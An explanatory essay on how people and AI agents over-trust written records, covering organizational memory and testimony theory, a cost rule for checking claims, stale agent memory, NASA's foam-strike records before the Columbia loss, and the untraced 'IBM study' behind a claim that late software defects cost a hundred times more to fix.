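# How people and AI agents over-trust written records in organizations

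## How organizations keep written claims and when relying on them is reasonable

Organizations rely on written statements such as procedures, wiki pages, bug reports, review decisions and test results. A *recorded claim* is any statement kept in writing that later readers may act on without talking to its author or seeing its evidence. Employees have always relied on recorded claims, and AI agents now do too. These agents are language models that use tools to take actions over several steps instead of only answering. They read the same wikis and bug trackers as their human colleagues, and many keep their own notes.

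Relying on written records usually works, but sometimes it goes wrong. In March 2026, an engineer at Amazon followed bad advice that an AI agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki page. Such a page is a *stale record*, meaning one that was once true, or once the best available, but is now out of date. Other recorded claims were already wrong when they were written. *Over-trust* means relying on a recorded claim more than its evidence, age and stakes justify. To apply this definition, we need some idea of how organizations come to hold written claims and a standard for when a reader may act on one without checking further.

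### Where an organization keeps what it knows

*Organizational memory* is what an organization retains from its past in documents, routines, systems and people. Most later work starts from a 1991 paper by James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson. Fiedler and Welpe (2010), in *How do organizations remember?*, quote its core definition, information from an organization's history "that can be brought to bear on present decisions". They also list the five "bins" in which Walsh and Ungson placed that information: what individual members recall, the culture (how members have learned to think and feel about problems), the logic by which the organization turns inputs into outputs, its formal structure, and the physical layout of the workplace.

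That list omits databases and paper files, which Ackerman and Halverson, in *Considering an Organization's Memory*, put down to oversight. The evidence behind the scheme was also thin. Walsh and Ungson cited no quantitative study of organizational memory, and according to Fiedler and Welpe, little had changed almost two decades later. Fiedler and Welpe's own survey of 122 people in multi-unit firms found that standardized procedures were associated with better organizational memory, and that codification, or writing knowledge down and storing it where anyone can find it, accounted for all of that link. A survey can't establish which came first, but the result suggests that organizations retain much of their knowledge through written records.

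*Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) explains why so many written claims reach readers without the reasons behind them. It argues that organizations learn by turning inferences from past events into routines, which include rules, forms, procedures and technologies as well as the beliefs that support them. Routines do not depend on the people who devised them and can survive heavy staff turnover. Newcomers get "the lessons, but not the history". A new engineer might learn, for example, that nobody releases software on a Friday, but never hear about the outage that led to the rule or the old release system that caused the outage. If the firm has since replaced that system, people who know only the rule cannot tell that the original reason for it is gone.

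The lesson may also have been wrong from the start. Levitt and March describe "superstitious learning", in which people feel strongly that they have learned something but are mistaken about how actions and outcomes are linked. When times are good or targets are low, an organization succeeds almost whatever it does, and success reinforces the routines it happened to adopt early. Which routines people recall later also depends little on whether the lessons behind them were true. People most easily recall the routines they have used often and recently, and those that belong to their own part of the organization.

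Levitt and March's remark on computers still applies. Automation makes retrieval easier and more reliable, but they called the reliability a mixed blessing because the expert systems of the 1980s had trouble reproducing the "casual validity checking" of older methods. Someone who had to ask a clerk for a figure might also learn that it was no longer valid.

Ackerman and Halverson observed this kind of checking during an 18-month study of a telephone hotline that answered employees' questions about benefits at a Silicon Valley company. In one call, an employee complained that the company's eye-care provider showed no coverage for her. The hotline worker, whom they call Joan, looked her up in a database built from payroll data and found that she did have coverage. Joan paused, then went to consult a senior colleague. She knew nothing about how the payroll group had created or maintained the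 record, but she treated it as authoritative because her group considered that database the better one on benefits. She then called the provider and persuaded its representative to accept the coverage.

Joan lacked the record's *provenance*, meaning where a claim came from, who made it, when, and on what evidence. Payroll has to strip out most of the background before another group can use its records, because readers would otherwise be overwhelmed by detail. Ackerman and Halverson therefore do not treat the loss as a defect that better software would fix. Without the background, the reader must decide what the record means for the case at hand and whether circumstances have changed. Ackerman and Halverson think this may sometimes be nearly impossible, because any one person sees so little of an organization.

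### Knowing whom to ask

Joan got help from a colleague. She knew who handled the odd cases, and the exchange took a few sentences. The psychologist Daniel Wegner called this kind of knowledge *transactive memory*. *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* (Wegner, Raymond and Erber, 1991) defines it as a shared system for encoding, storing and retrieving information, and compares it to a group of computers with physically separate memories. The computers can share what they hold if each keeps a directory, a short and current list of the others' contents. People keep similar directories of one another. They start with stereotypes and improve on them by agreement (whoever takes on the bills becomes the source on money) and by noticing who is better at what and who heard a piece of news first or most recently.

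An experiment tested this with 59 dating couples. Some people worked with their own partner and others with a stranger. Each pair silently studied 64 sentences, each with an item to remember from one of seven categories, such as food or history, and then each person wrote down what they could recall. The experimenters told some pairs which member should remember which categories. Without these instructions, couples recalled 31.4 items between them and strangers 27.6, a difference that Wegner and colleagues call not particularly robust. With the instructions, couples recalled only 23.8 items and strangers 30.1, probably because the assigned division of labour interfered with the one couples already had.

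Researchers have since extended the idea from couples to work groups, where Lewis and Herndon (2011) describe it as a shared division of cognitive labor. But Wegner and colleagues point out that when responsibilities are unclear, each partner may fail to store an item because they expect the other to store it. Checking can fail for the same reason, as when ten people read a wiki page and each assumes that whoever knows the subject is checking it.

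### Trust by default, or only with grounds

Philosophers treat relying on a written claim as a case of testimony, which covers anything people learn from what others say or write. Hardly anyone denies that testimony gives knowledge. *Testimony* (Gelfert, 2018) describes the debate as one over the "how" and the "when".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, describes two main camps. Reductionists, following David Hume, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that those reasons must not themselves rest on testimony. Otherwise, they argue, it would be fine to believe a random blogger. Non-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, hold that people may presume that what others tell them is true unless they have a "defeater", a reason to think the statement false or unlikely. They point out that nobody has time to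 confirm more than a small fraction of what they are told, and that a traveller who asks a stranger the way to the hotel seems justified in believing the answer. Critics of this view cite the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's example of someone who finds a notebook dropped by aliens. It is written in what looks like English and reports that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no defeater but still lacks any reason to believe the report.

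An unsigned wiki page lies between the stranger and the notebook. Suppose an engineer acts on one and it turns out to be right. By the reductionist standard, she still over-trusted it unless she had her own grounds for thinking such pages reliable. By the other standard, she over-trusted it only if she passed over a warning sign, such as a last edit four years ago or a reference to a server that no longer exists.

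In practice the gap is narrower than that, because people inside an organization usually have grounds for relying on its records. The engineer may have relied on the wiki two hundred times and found it wrong twice. But that track record only counts if it concerns the right kind of page. Elizabeth Fricker objected to treating all testimony alike, because people are far more reliable on some subjects than on others, and a staff phone list and a three-year-old capacity estimate differ in the same way. On the other side, some non-reductionists add that the hearer must watch for reasons to doubt the claim. On one hybrid view, the hearer needs only enough reason to make reliance not irrational, while the speaker must in fact be reliable. That view probably fits organizational records best, since it leaves part of the burden with whoever keeps the page.

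### When a check pays

None of these positions tells a reader how much checking is enough. For that, a simple rule from the arithmetic of expected costs will do. Check a recorded claim when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the claim is wrong, d the chance that a check would reveal the error, L the loss from acting on the claim if it is wrong, and c the cost of checking. The left-hand side is the loss that a check saves on average.

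An engineer is about to build on a claim that has a 2% chance of being wrong. A check would take half an hour and catch the error four times in five. If the claim is wrong and she misses it, she loses 50 hours of work. The expected saving from checking is 0.02 × 0.8 × 50 = 0.8 hours, which is more than the half hour the check takes, so she should check. If the chance of error were 0.5%, the expected saving would drop to 0.005 × 0.8 × 50 = 0.2 hours, less than the time the check takes. With the same detection rate, potential loss and checking time, the break-even point is a 1.25% chance of error, or one wrong claim in eighty.

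Suppose a firm has a thousand claims of the more reliable sort, five of which are wrong. If it checks none of them, it loses 250 hours to the five errors. If it checks them all, it spends 500 hours on checking and still misses one error on average, for a total loss of 550 hours. Not checking is therefore the better policy, even though it will lead to five embarrassing cases in which someone acts on a false claim that half an hour of checking would probably have exposed.

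None of those five episodes is a *verification lapse*, which is a failure to check a recorded claim when checking was possible and worthwhile. An unchecked claim that proved false is not enough to establish a lapse, since most unchecked reliance is reasonable. The relevant p is what a careful reader could have estimated beforehand from the information available. This is easy to forget after an accident, when everyone knows the claim was wrong.

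However, p and d can change. Age raises p. If half a percent of a wiki's pages go out of date each month, a page that was correct when new crosses the one-in-eighty threshold during its third month. The value of d depends on where the checker looks. A colleague who got the claim from the same page will confirm it whether or not it is true, so asking that colleague has a d of roughly zero. Levitt and March saw the same effect between firms, where part of what each learns from the others is probably an echo of what it already believed. A *citation chain*, a series of texts in which each supports a claim by citing an earlier one, can produce the same echo in print.

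Checking a claim can also be worthwhile for a group when it isn't for any one member. If ten engineers separately rely on the 0.5% claim, each with 50 hours at stake, none of them has reason to check it, because checking would take half an hour and save each an expected 0.2 hours. But one check, with the result written on the page, would save the ten of them an expected 2 hours in total. The firm can therefore check too little even when every reader decides sensibly. The problem is worse when the person who would have to do the checking isn't the one who would bear the loss.

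### How a record reaches an AI agent

An agent can encounter a recorded claim in its prompt, in documents it retrieves, or in its own stored memory. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses the first two. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) describes how a file called CLAUDE.md gives the agent persistent context about the project, while search and file-reading tools let it open the current code when needed. Other systems rank passages from a document store by how similar in meaning they are to the question, then add the best matches to the prompt. *Agent memory* is text that an agent or its software stores in one session and reads in a later one. Software often produces this text by rewriting conversations or records as short statements, a step called *consolidation*.

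By any of these routes, the agent receives text. A wiki passage usually comes without its author's name or edit history, and nothing in it shows whether the people who run the system still believe it. Joan could ask a colleague nearby and had a fair idea of which database her group trusted. An agent may be able to find out some of this if it can see the version history or message staff, but it has to choose to check, and a confidently worded, well-formatted passage gives it little reason to.

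Several recent papers argue that the missing information should be kept with the text. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues that an agent should treat a first-hand observation differently from a claim reported by an untrusted agent. The agent can do this only if its memory records which kind each item is. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends storing each memory item with its origin, revisions and the conditions under which it holds.

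An agent's own notes are in one respect its riskiest source, though they may look like the safest. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) describes an agent that retrieves a summary cut off from its source and confidently tells a user, in the first person, that the user had asked for some information to be made public. Repeated retrieval and re-summarizing can then make such a claim appear to corroborate itself. Consolidation can also remove a *hedge*, wording such as "probably" or "not yet verified" that marks a claim as uncertain. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), another survey, identifies consolidation as the point where a tentative finding can become a firm one without anyone noticing.

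A note that accurately reflects its source can still go stale, and nothing in its text will show this. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) gives an example. Software derives a one-line memory from an experiment record on day 31. On day 68 a new record replaces the old one, but nobody updates the memory, and on day 79 the agent has to make a decision. The memory reads the same as it would if the old record were still current, and its provenance is still correct, since it did come from the day 31 record. Because staleness depends on how the memory compares with the current record, the agent can detect it only by checking that record.

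An agent can often check a claim quickly. If it can reopen a live file in 36 seconds, c falls to 0.01 hours, and with d and L as before, a check is worthwhile whenever the claim has more than one chance in 4,000 of being wrong. That supports the advice in *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* to treat retrieved content as a hypothesis until the agent has re-checked it against the live environment. But a long task can depend on hundreds of stored claims, and many of them have no live file to open, so the agent would have to interrupt a person to check them.

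One way to reduce checking is to store the reasons along with the conclusion. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) starts from a problem that Levitt and March described in firms. Every record in an agent's memory can be accurate even though the grounds for an earlier verdict have since failed somewhere the agent doesn't see. When the memory also listed what each verdict rested on, and the agent consulted that list before acting, it was nearly as safe as an agent that checked everything. In the main setting, it also made 37% fewer verification calls. The method protects the agent only to the extent that whoever writes the memory records those reasons.

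## The foam-strike records before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia

NASA wrote down its reasons for flying the space shuttle with known defects, and senior managers reviewed those reasons before each launch. One defect was that insulating foam broke off the fuel tank. The written reasons for tolerating this were poor, but reviewers accepted them for about twenty years. On January 16, 2003, about 82 seconds after the shuttle Columbia lifted off, a piece of this foam hit its left wing. During re-entry on February 1, hot air entered through the damage and melted the wing's aluminium structure. Columbia broke up, and all seven crew members died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reprints many of the slides, emails and meeting transcripts, so readers can trace what each group of engineers and managers knew, and when.

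### From forbidden event to maintenance job

The shuttle's external tank held liquid hydrogen at −423°F and liquid oxygen at −297°F. Foam kept ice from forming on the tank, because falling ice could damage the orbiter, the winged vehicle that carried the crew. The design requirements also prohibited falling foam, allowing no debris from the tank's critical zone except normal wear from heating. Engineers therefore designed the orbiter's heat shield to withstand only impacts below 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a one-ounce weight dropped an inch. The shield consisted mainly of fragile tiles, with reinforced carbon panels along the front edges of the wings.

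Columbia's first flight, in 1981, violated the requirement. NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles, and engineers said they would have had a hard time clearing the flight if they had known what the tank would shed. Foam kept falling on later flights, and cameras caught it on 65 of the 79 missions for which NASA had pictures. Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a block of foam shaped by hand where the front of the orbiter joined the tank.

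When NASA noticed a serious loss, it normally opened an "In-Flight Anomaly". A named group then had to resolve the problem, or prove it harmless, before the next launch. The Board traced how NASA disposed of these entries:

| Flight | Foam loss or damage | How NASA recorded it |
|---|---|---|
| STS-7, June 1983 | A 19 by 12 inch piece of the bipod ramp | Closed the anomaly once workers had repaired the tiles |
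| STS-32R, January 1990 | Five holes in the tank's foam, the largest reaching into the bipod ramp | Blamed trapped gas and made small vent holes |
| STS-35, December 1990 | About ten patches of foam from a joint in the tank | "Not a safety-of-flight concern" |
| STS-50, June 1992 | A 26 by 10 inch piece from the bipod area, and the largest area of tile damage in shuttle history | "Accepted flight risk" in one office, "not considered a flight or safety issue" in another |
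| STS-56 and STS-58, 1993 | Foam from other parts of the tank | "In-family", meaning within past experience |
| STS-87, November 1997 | 109 marks on the orbiter longer than an inch | Closed the anomaly after STS-101, with shedding at an "acceptable level" |
| STS-112, October 2002 | A 4 by 5 by 12 inch piece of the bipod ramp | Opened no anomaly |

The mistake is already present in the first entry, where repairing the tiles dealt with the damage but the closing documents for the next flight did not mention correcting the foam. By 1992 one office was calling a foam strike an "accepted risk", which NASA defined as a known threat that the program tolerates, while another was calling the same event "no safety-of-flight issue", which meant that there was no threat to the crew or vehicle. After 1997 engineers spent nine flights testing changes to the foam, but these only brought shedding back to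 its earlier level. NASA was now comparing the debris from each flight with the usual amount, although the written requirement was still that there be none.

NASA also had evidence that debris strikes could be dangerous. In 1988 debris from a booster knocked a tile off the shuttle Atlantis and left 707 marks. The missing tile happened to sit over a thick aluminium plate, and the mission's commander later told the Board that without the plate the heat might have burned through. Investigators of that flight recommended that the program seek design changes to eliminate sources of debris. Fourteen years later, managers dealing with a similar strike made no use of the episode.

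### The argument approved in October 2002

The foam that came off during STS-112 dented one of the boosters' attachment rings. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the loss as an anomaly, as NASA had done for every earlier bipod foam loss it knew about. The program's managers instead assigned an "action", a lesser category, asking the tank project to find the cause. They set a deadline of December 5, after the planned date of the next launch, and later postponed it until after Columbia's flight.

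On October 31 they met to approve that next launch, STS-113, which flew before Columbia's STS-107 despite its number. Jerry Smelser, who managed the tank project, argued on two slides that foam had never been a "safety of flight" issue, that 112 flights had passed without dangerous damage, that experienced workers had applied the foam and that the ramp's design had not changed. He concluded that the tank was safe to fly with "no added risk". In fact, the ramp's design had changed with the 76th tank. His other premises may have been true, but they gave little reason to expect a safe flight because, as the Board pointed out, even if the chance of losing foam had not risen, it was still as high as before.

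NASA's safety office also calculated a 99% probability that foam would not come off the same area again. It used a period of 61 flights that excluded the foam losses of 1983, 1990 and 1992, and it treated the right ramp as equally likely to shed foam, although nobody had seen foam missing there. At the time, NASA knew of four losses from the left ramp and had usable pictures of it from 71 flights, which gives a rate of nearly 6%. When the Board had the old pictures searched again, NASA found two more losses. Including the one on Columbia's last flight, the total was seven in 72 flights, or about 10%.

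The reviewers insisted on the term "accepted risk" instead of "not a safety-of-flight issue", then approved the launch. Nobody updated Hazard Report 37, the 1992 document on which the "accepted risk" label was based. NASA had a process for revising a hazard analysis when engineers changed a part, but not when a part did not perform as expected.

Program rules required the next review to discuss open anomalies but not open actions. The October strike was classed as an action, so the documents for Columbia's launch review do not discuss it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also found that NASA's problem-reporting database listed only the foam strikes that managers had declared anomalies. Anyone searching it for a trend would therefore have seen too few strikes.

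Five days after Columbia's launch, Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team and had attended the October review, asked to see the October argument again. She then emailed her superior that the "rationale was lousy then and still is". She had checked the record and judged it correctly, but she mainly wanted to know whether it would support the next launch, and she didn't reopen the question of whether foam could harm the vehicle already in orbit. That same morning, an engineering manager reminded Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the heat shield, how the October review had treated foam. The Board thought the precedent was hard to resist, because calling foam dangerous now would mean contradicting the program's most rigorous review, in which many of those involved had taken part.

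### What the Crater tool could estimate

Engineers from NASA and its contractors formed a Debris Assessment Team to work out what the foam had done. For the tiles, Boeing's analysts used Crater, a formula that began in 1966 as a way to estimate damage from tiny meteoroids. Engineers later adapted it to shuttle tiles:

depth = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ₁^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) ÷ (S^(1/4) × ρ₂^(1/6))

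L and d are the length and diameter of the debris, and ρ₁ is its density. V is the part of its speed directed straight into the tile, and V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. S and ρ₂ are the tile's strength and density. The constant 0.0195 comes from fitting the formula to tests. For debris of a given shape, density and speed, the predicted depth of the hole is proportional to d.

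Tests supported that proportion only for small objects. Engineers had fired pieces of at most 3 cubic inches at single tiles. The formula was validated for values of d up to 2 inches, but the analysts had to enter 6. They put the volume of the foam at up to 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times that of the largest test piece. The Board later estimated 1,200 cubic inches, still 400 times that of the largest test piece. Nobody had tested larger pieces because engineers did not believe that such debris could hit the orbiter. The tool's calibration therefore still reflected the old requirement long after flights had shown it to be false.

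Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile. The team discounted this because Crater had predicted more damage than occurred in tests with small pieces, and because the formula did not allow for a denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. The point about the denser layer had some merit. But the team also assumed that Crater would overpredict the damage from a piece hundreds of times larger, and nobody had evidence for that.

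The reasoning about the carbon panels, where the foam had struck, was weaker still. Analysts used a similar formula that engineers had calibrated in 1984 with small pieces of ice. It predicted that a strike at more than 15 degrees would penetrate the panels. One of the possible impacts the team considered was a foam strike on the panels at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the analysts judged that this strike would not penetrate. Some engineers were uncomfortable with that judgment, but the team did no further analysis of the panels.

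### How the caveat travelled

The analyst who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had reservations about applying it to such a large piece of foam. Until that mission, a more experienced Boeing group in California had handled or overseen such work, but he did not consult them.

On January 24 the team briefed the manager of the engineering support room for about 40 minutes. Its members stressed that they did not know where the foam had hit and that it was far larger than anything in Crater's test data. But their key slide was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration" and gave the size comparison, 1,920 cubic inches against 3, in its last line. Edward Tufte, a specialist in presenting information whose analysis the Board printed, proposed a title stating that the test data showed the models were irrelevant. He also counted five uses of "significant" or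 "significantly" on the slide, with meanings ranging from a detectable effect to damage that would kill the crew.

An hour later the support room's manager, Don McCormack, summarized the work for Ham's team in about three minutes, without the slides. He called Crater the "official evaluation tool" and said there was "a lot of uncertainty" about the size of the debris, its angle and where it had hit. He didn't mention that the foam was far outside the tool's tested range. The managers therefore heard that the numbers fed into Crater were uncertain, but not that Crater might be useless even with perfect numbers. Ham asked whether the damage would be "a turnaround issue only", meaning repairs between flights, and McCormack agreed.

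The support room's log recorded that there appeared to be "no safety of flight issue". The official minutes did not mention the debris strike. The night before, a flight director had written to Columbia's commander and pilot that there was "absolutely no concern for entry".

### The requests for photographs

The engineers knew they lacked pictures of the orbiter in space, which the Defense Department could take. NASA and contractor staff asked for such pictures three times. The head of the photo analysts asked on the second day of the flight. On the sixth day, a contractor's manager asked by telephone, and Rocha emailed his engineering managers on behalf of the assessment team to ask whether NASA could "beg" for outside help.

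Two managers contacted the Defense Department about getting pictures, and it began to prepare. NASA cancelled the request the next morning, within 90 minutes of making it. Ham had asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for the pictures, and none knew of one, but she did not ask the assessment team. The team then learned that it had to show a "mandatory" need, but it could not show how bad the damage was without pictures. The Board described this as an inverted burden of proof, since the engineers had to prove that the vehicle was unsafe.

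According to notes that the Board obtained, Ham said that even if the pictures revealed damage, "we couldn't do anything about it". This claim, which would have made the pictures useless, was also untested. At the Board's request, NASA later studied a rescue by Atlantis and a repair in orbit, and the Board concluded that the crew might have returned safely. Managers also doubted that the pictures would be sharp enough, but nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know, and the Board found no sign that anyone had tried to find out. Taking the pictures would have required some manoeuvring and interrupted the science experiments. With seven lives at stake, even a modest chance of serious damage justified taking them, so the refusal was a verification lapse.

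### Normalization of deviance, or pressure and rank

The best-known explanation of this history comes from the study of an earlier accident, the loss of the shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Hot gas had escaped through a booster joint that rubber O-rings should have sealed, and NASA had seen the rings erode on previous flights. In her 1996 book on the launch decision, the sociologist Diane Vaughan proposed the *normalization of deviance*, in which people in an organization gradually come to treat departures from its own standards as normal. She rejected the usual account, which Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision* summarizes, that managers under schedule and budget pressure knowingly overrode the engineers who objected to the launch.

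The process starts when engineers study a first violation, decide that the design can tolerate the damage, and let the next flight go ahead. They now expect the problem, so its recurrence seems to confirm their analysis. When a somewhat worse case does no lasting harm, they widen the range of what they consider normal. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared this range to an elastic waistband. On this account, the engineers were not knowingly gambling, because they looked at incidents one at a time, often with trouble-free flights in between, and each decision seemed sound to them.

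The foam entries from 1983 to 2002 fit this description closely. According to the NASA history volume *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, Vaughan largely wrote the chapter that draws the parallel, so the Board's endorsement adds less support than it seems to. That chapter also notes that the booster engineers had left a trail of growing concern before Challenger, while investigators found no such trail for foam.

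There is also good evidence of schedule pressure. NASA had promised to launch a section of the space station called Node 2 by February 19, 2004, which meant flying ten missions in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. A long delay to STS-113 would also have kept a station crew in orbit beyond its 180-day limit. Schedule pressure, unlike gradual drift, explains why managers broke with their usual practice in October 2002 by not opening an anomaly. The Board found only that the schedule "may have begun to influence" such decisions.

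But schedule pressure alone can't explain why NASA kept flying despite the foam strikes. In the summer of 2002, with the same date approaching, NASA grounded the whole fleet over technical problems found on the shuttle Discovery, so it was willing to lose time over a defect it considered dangerous. Managers didn't treat foam that way because they had long classified it as a maintenance issue. Pressure probably made them less willing to reconsider that classification.

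Rank explains more about the flight itself than normalization does. People asked for photographs, so not everyone had come to see foam as normal. Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", but he never sent it because he did not want to go over his managers' heads. Other members of the team told investigators that they had feared ridicule. Broader versions of Vaughan's idea can account for this. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* counts production pressure and poor communication among the causes of normalization. But a version that broad includes the competing explanations, which makes it difficult to test. The narrower version explains the long decline in concern about foam, but only part of what happened in January 2003.

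### Trusted records and refused evidence

Most of the harm from over-trusting records occurred before the launch. In October 2002 a careful reader could have found the design change, the earlier ramp losses and the contradiction between the two labels in NASA's files, without any new test or photograph. Finding them might not have stopped Columbia's flight, but managers would have had no recent approval to rely on when the foam struck.

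Once Columbia was in orbit, no document could show where the foam had hit or what it had broken, however carefully people read it. The assessment team relied too heavily on Crater's supposed conservatism, but it also knew that it needed pictures and asked for them. The managers who refused that request were mainly responsible for the failure at that stage.

Officials still relied on the records when they refused images. On January 29, a NASA safety official and the head of space flight, William Readdy, discussed an offer of military photographs. Readdy was willing to accept, but he gave the photographs low priority because the management team had already concluded that the strike was not a safety-of-flight issue. They were to be taken only if this interfered with nothing else. NASA never got them, and Columbia began its return on February 1.

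## The claim that late software defects cost a hundred times more

Many software engineers believe that a defect, or bug, costs more to fix the later a team finds it, and up to a hundred times more once customers have the software. People who want more money for design reviews and early testing often cite the figure. Many credit it to a study by the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute", but nobody has been able to produce that study. NASA's managers, by contrast, could have checked the case for flying against files the agency already held.

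### From course notes to an IBM study

Laurent Bossavit, a software developer who wrote a book about his profession's folklore, traced the figure through the texts that cite it to Roger Pressman's textbook *Software Engineering: A Practitioner's Approach*, first published in 1982. He posted the results in *Degrees of intellectual dishonesty*, under the name Morendil (2016). In the textbook's fifth edition, an error that costs 1 unit to correct during design costs 6.5 units just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. Pressman wrote that the ratios were "based on actual cost data collected for large software projects". He cited 1981 course notes from the IBM institute, titled "Implementing Software Inspections".

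A reader who owned the first edition told Bossavit that it gave 67 units after release, with no range. Neither of them could explain why the number had changed.

Some later writers cited the source carefully. In a 1995 article, Van Megen and colleagues cited the IBM notes and added that Pressman had summarized them, so readers could see that the figure was second-hand. In 2000 the consultant Johanna Rothman illustrated the trend with costs she called hypothetical, and she gave the page number in Pressman.

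In 2007 an article by Joe Marasco attributed the cost figures to "Pressman and Grady" without naming a work by either. Three years later, April Ritscher of Microsoft used almost the same sentence, with the same two names, and did not credit Marasco. Bossavit treats a shared mistake like this as a sign of copying, because someone who had opened the original source would be unlikely to repeat it.

Other writers left out Pressman and credited the institute directly. Mukesh Soni wrote that the institute "has reported" the figure, and Shanai Ardi credited it in a 2008 thesis. Soni's version doesn't make sense, because it says an error found after release costs up to 100 times more than one found in the maintenance phase, which itself comes after release.

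A 2014 conference paper credited the institute's researchers with finding a ratio of 200 to 1 in 2009. But the paper cites a white paper from a different part of IBM, which took its data from a 1988 article by two people at the defence contractor TRW.

Writers who left Pressman out of their citations also dropped the words "course notes", which were the best warning in this citation chain. Spending an afternoon tracing references may not be worthwhile for a blog post, but it clearly is for a standard textbook. Bossavit doesn't much blame Pressman for using the notes in 1982, when the field was young, but he does blame him for keeping them in later editions. Pressman replaced them in the seventh edition, in 2010, with figures that Bossavit traced partly to data from before 1977 and partly to a number he says a consultancy made up.

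### What is known about the institute

The institute was an IBM training unit, operating in Los Angeles by 1967, that taught courses to managers and computer professionals. Bossavit thinks it stopped using that name in the late 1970s, which fits poorly with course notes dated 1981. He found no sign that it did research.

Nobody has produced the course notes or the project data behind them, but that doesn't prove the data never existed. The reader with the first edition, who had worked for the British computer maker ICL, said he had once owned IBM reports showing costs of the same order of magnitude. Bossavit asked to see them and promised to correct his writing if they held up. No report appears in the rest of their exchange.

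Bossavit's correction lost some of its hedges as it spread, much as the original claim had. In *I \*\*\*\*ing hate Science* (Computer Things, 2021), the programmer Hillel Wayne wrote that the IBM study "doesn't exist" and that, as far as anybody knows, the chart is "completely made up". Bossavit had shown only that the source is missing and that the institute was a training programme.

Websites still present the figure as a research finding. reworkcost.pages.dev's *The Canonical Rework Studies*, updated in May 2026, dates the study to 1995. It lists IBM's internal projects as the sample and phase-by-phase cost analysis as the method, though it says neither is fully public. It also provides a ready-made reference and says that a 2001 article by Barry Boehm and Victor Basili cites the study, but that article does not mention the institute.

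TestDino sells software-testing tools, and its *Bug Cost and Escape Rate Report* introduces a table of ratios as what the institute "actually found". Pressman's ratios start from an error found in design, but this table starts from requirements, the earlier stage when a team decides what the software must do. TestDino recommends the table to managers whose finance chief asks why they need more testing equipment.

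The page with the 1995 date is more misleading than a bare assertion because a careful reader, or an AI agent told to check provenance, would look for a date, a sample and a method and find all three.

### Boehm's original data

The claim could still be true despite its missing source, and it has better evidence than the course notes. Boehm published a rising cost curve in 1976 and again in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) describes the data behind the curve, which covered large systems from IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. On the larger projects, the cost of a fix rose about a hundredfold even before delivery. A second line, for small projects, was much flatter. The original studies did not publish their individual data points, and in two of them it is unclear whether "cost" meant working time or money.

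A different IBM source does exist. In a 1976 paper on inspecting designs and code, Fagan wrote that reworking errors costs more the later it happens. Pressman's course notes were also about inspections, and their ratios may have come from the same work, but nobody has shown that they did.

Boehm himself later qualified the claim. Boehm and Basili wrote in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (2001) that a fix after delivery is "often 100 times more expensive" than one during requirements and design. They added "often" because the ratio for small, noncritical systems was closer to 5 to 1. Good architecture could also reduce the ratio in large systems by confining most fixes to small modules.

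According to TechWell's *What Does It Really Cost to Fix a Software Defect?* (2013), Bossavit found that Boehm had misrepresented the few studies he cited for the curve, and that one of them showed a 2 to 1 ratio in the opposite direction.

The curve has less independent support than its many citations suggest. Menzies and colleagues found that nearly every citation led back to Boehm's book or related works. A 2004 report on NASA projects listed nine sets of ratios as the results of "studies", but only Boehm's came from actual project data, and four were fictitious examples. The few other measurements vary widely. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM told a workshop that fixes after delivery on large projects cost 137 and 117 times as much as early ones, but did not provide the data. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, some noncritical defects took an average of 1.2 hours to fix early in a project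 and 1.5 hours late.

### The test on 171 projects

Menzies and colleagues then tested the belief on newer data. They started with 212 projects completed between 2006 and 2014 and dropped 41 with fewer than 30 defects, leaving 171. All the teams used the Team Software Process, in which developers log their working time in minutes and record the phases in which each defect arose and was removed. The researchers estimated the time per defect by dividing the time spent on a task, such as a review or test session, by the number of defects it dealt with.

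They grouped defects by the phase in which they arose and compared repair times across the later phases. They counted a difference only if it passed a significance test at 99% confidence and was not small. These are some of the median times in minutes, with gaps where there were too few defects to report:

| Where the defect arose | Earliest check listed | Unit test | Integration test | System test | Acceptance test |
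|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before development | 10 | 12 | 15 | 11 | – |
| Planning | 8 | 24 | – | – | – |
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 | – |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 | 14 |
| Coding | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 | 16 |

The only difference that passed the test was for defects from planning, which took three times as long to fix in unit testing, where developers test their own code, as in an early review. Even among the slowest repairs, at the 90th percentile, the largest increase was also threefold, from 42 to 126 minutes for requirements defects that remained until system testing.

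The most serious objection is that the data stop at delivery, while the hundredfold ratio concerns defects found after release. Menzies and colleagues reply that Boehm's curve already climbs steeply before delivery, so some of that climb should have appeared in the data. This is a good argument against Boehm's curve, but it doesn't settle how much defects cost to fix after release, when new kinds of cost arise. For example, customers may have to ship back a faulty device if it has no network connection.

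The projects may also have been unusually easy. Half lasted 61 days or less, and the typical team had six people, so even Boehm and Basili would have expected a modest ratio. The Team Software Process strongly emphasizes catching errors early, and teams that choose it may be more disciplined than most. Two of the four researchers worked for the institute that developed it, which they disclosed. The analysis did not separate serious defects from trivial ones, and about a quarter of the fixes were to documentation.

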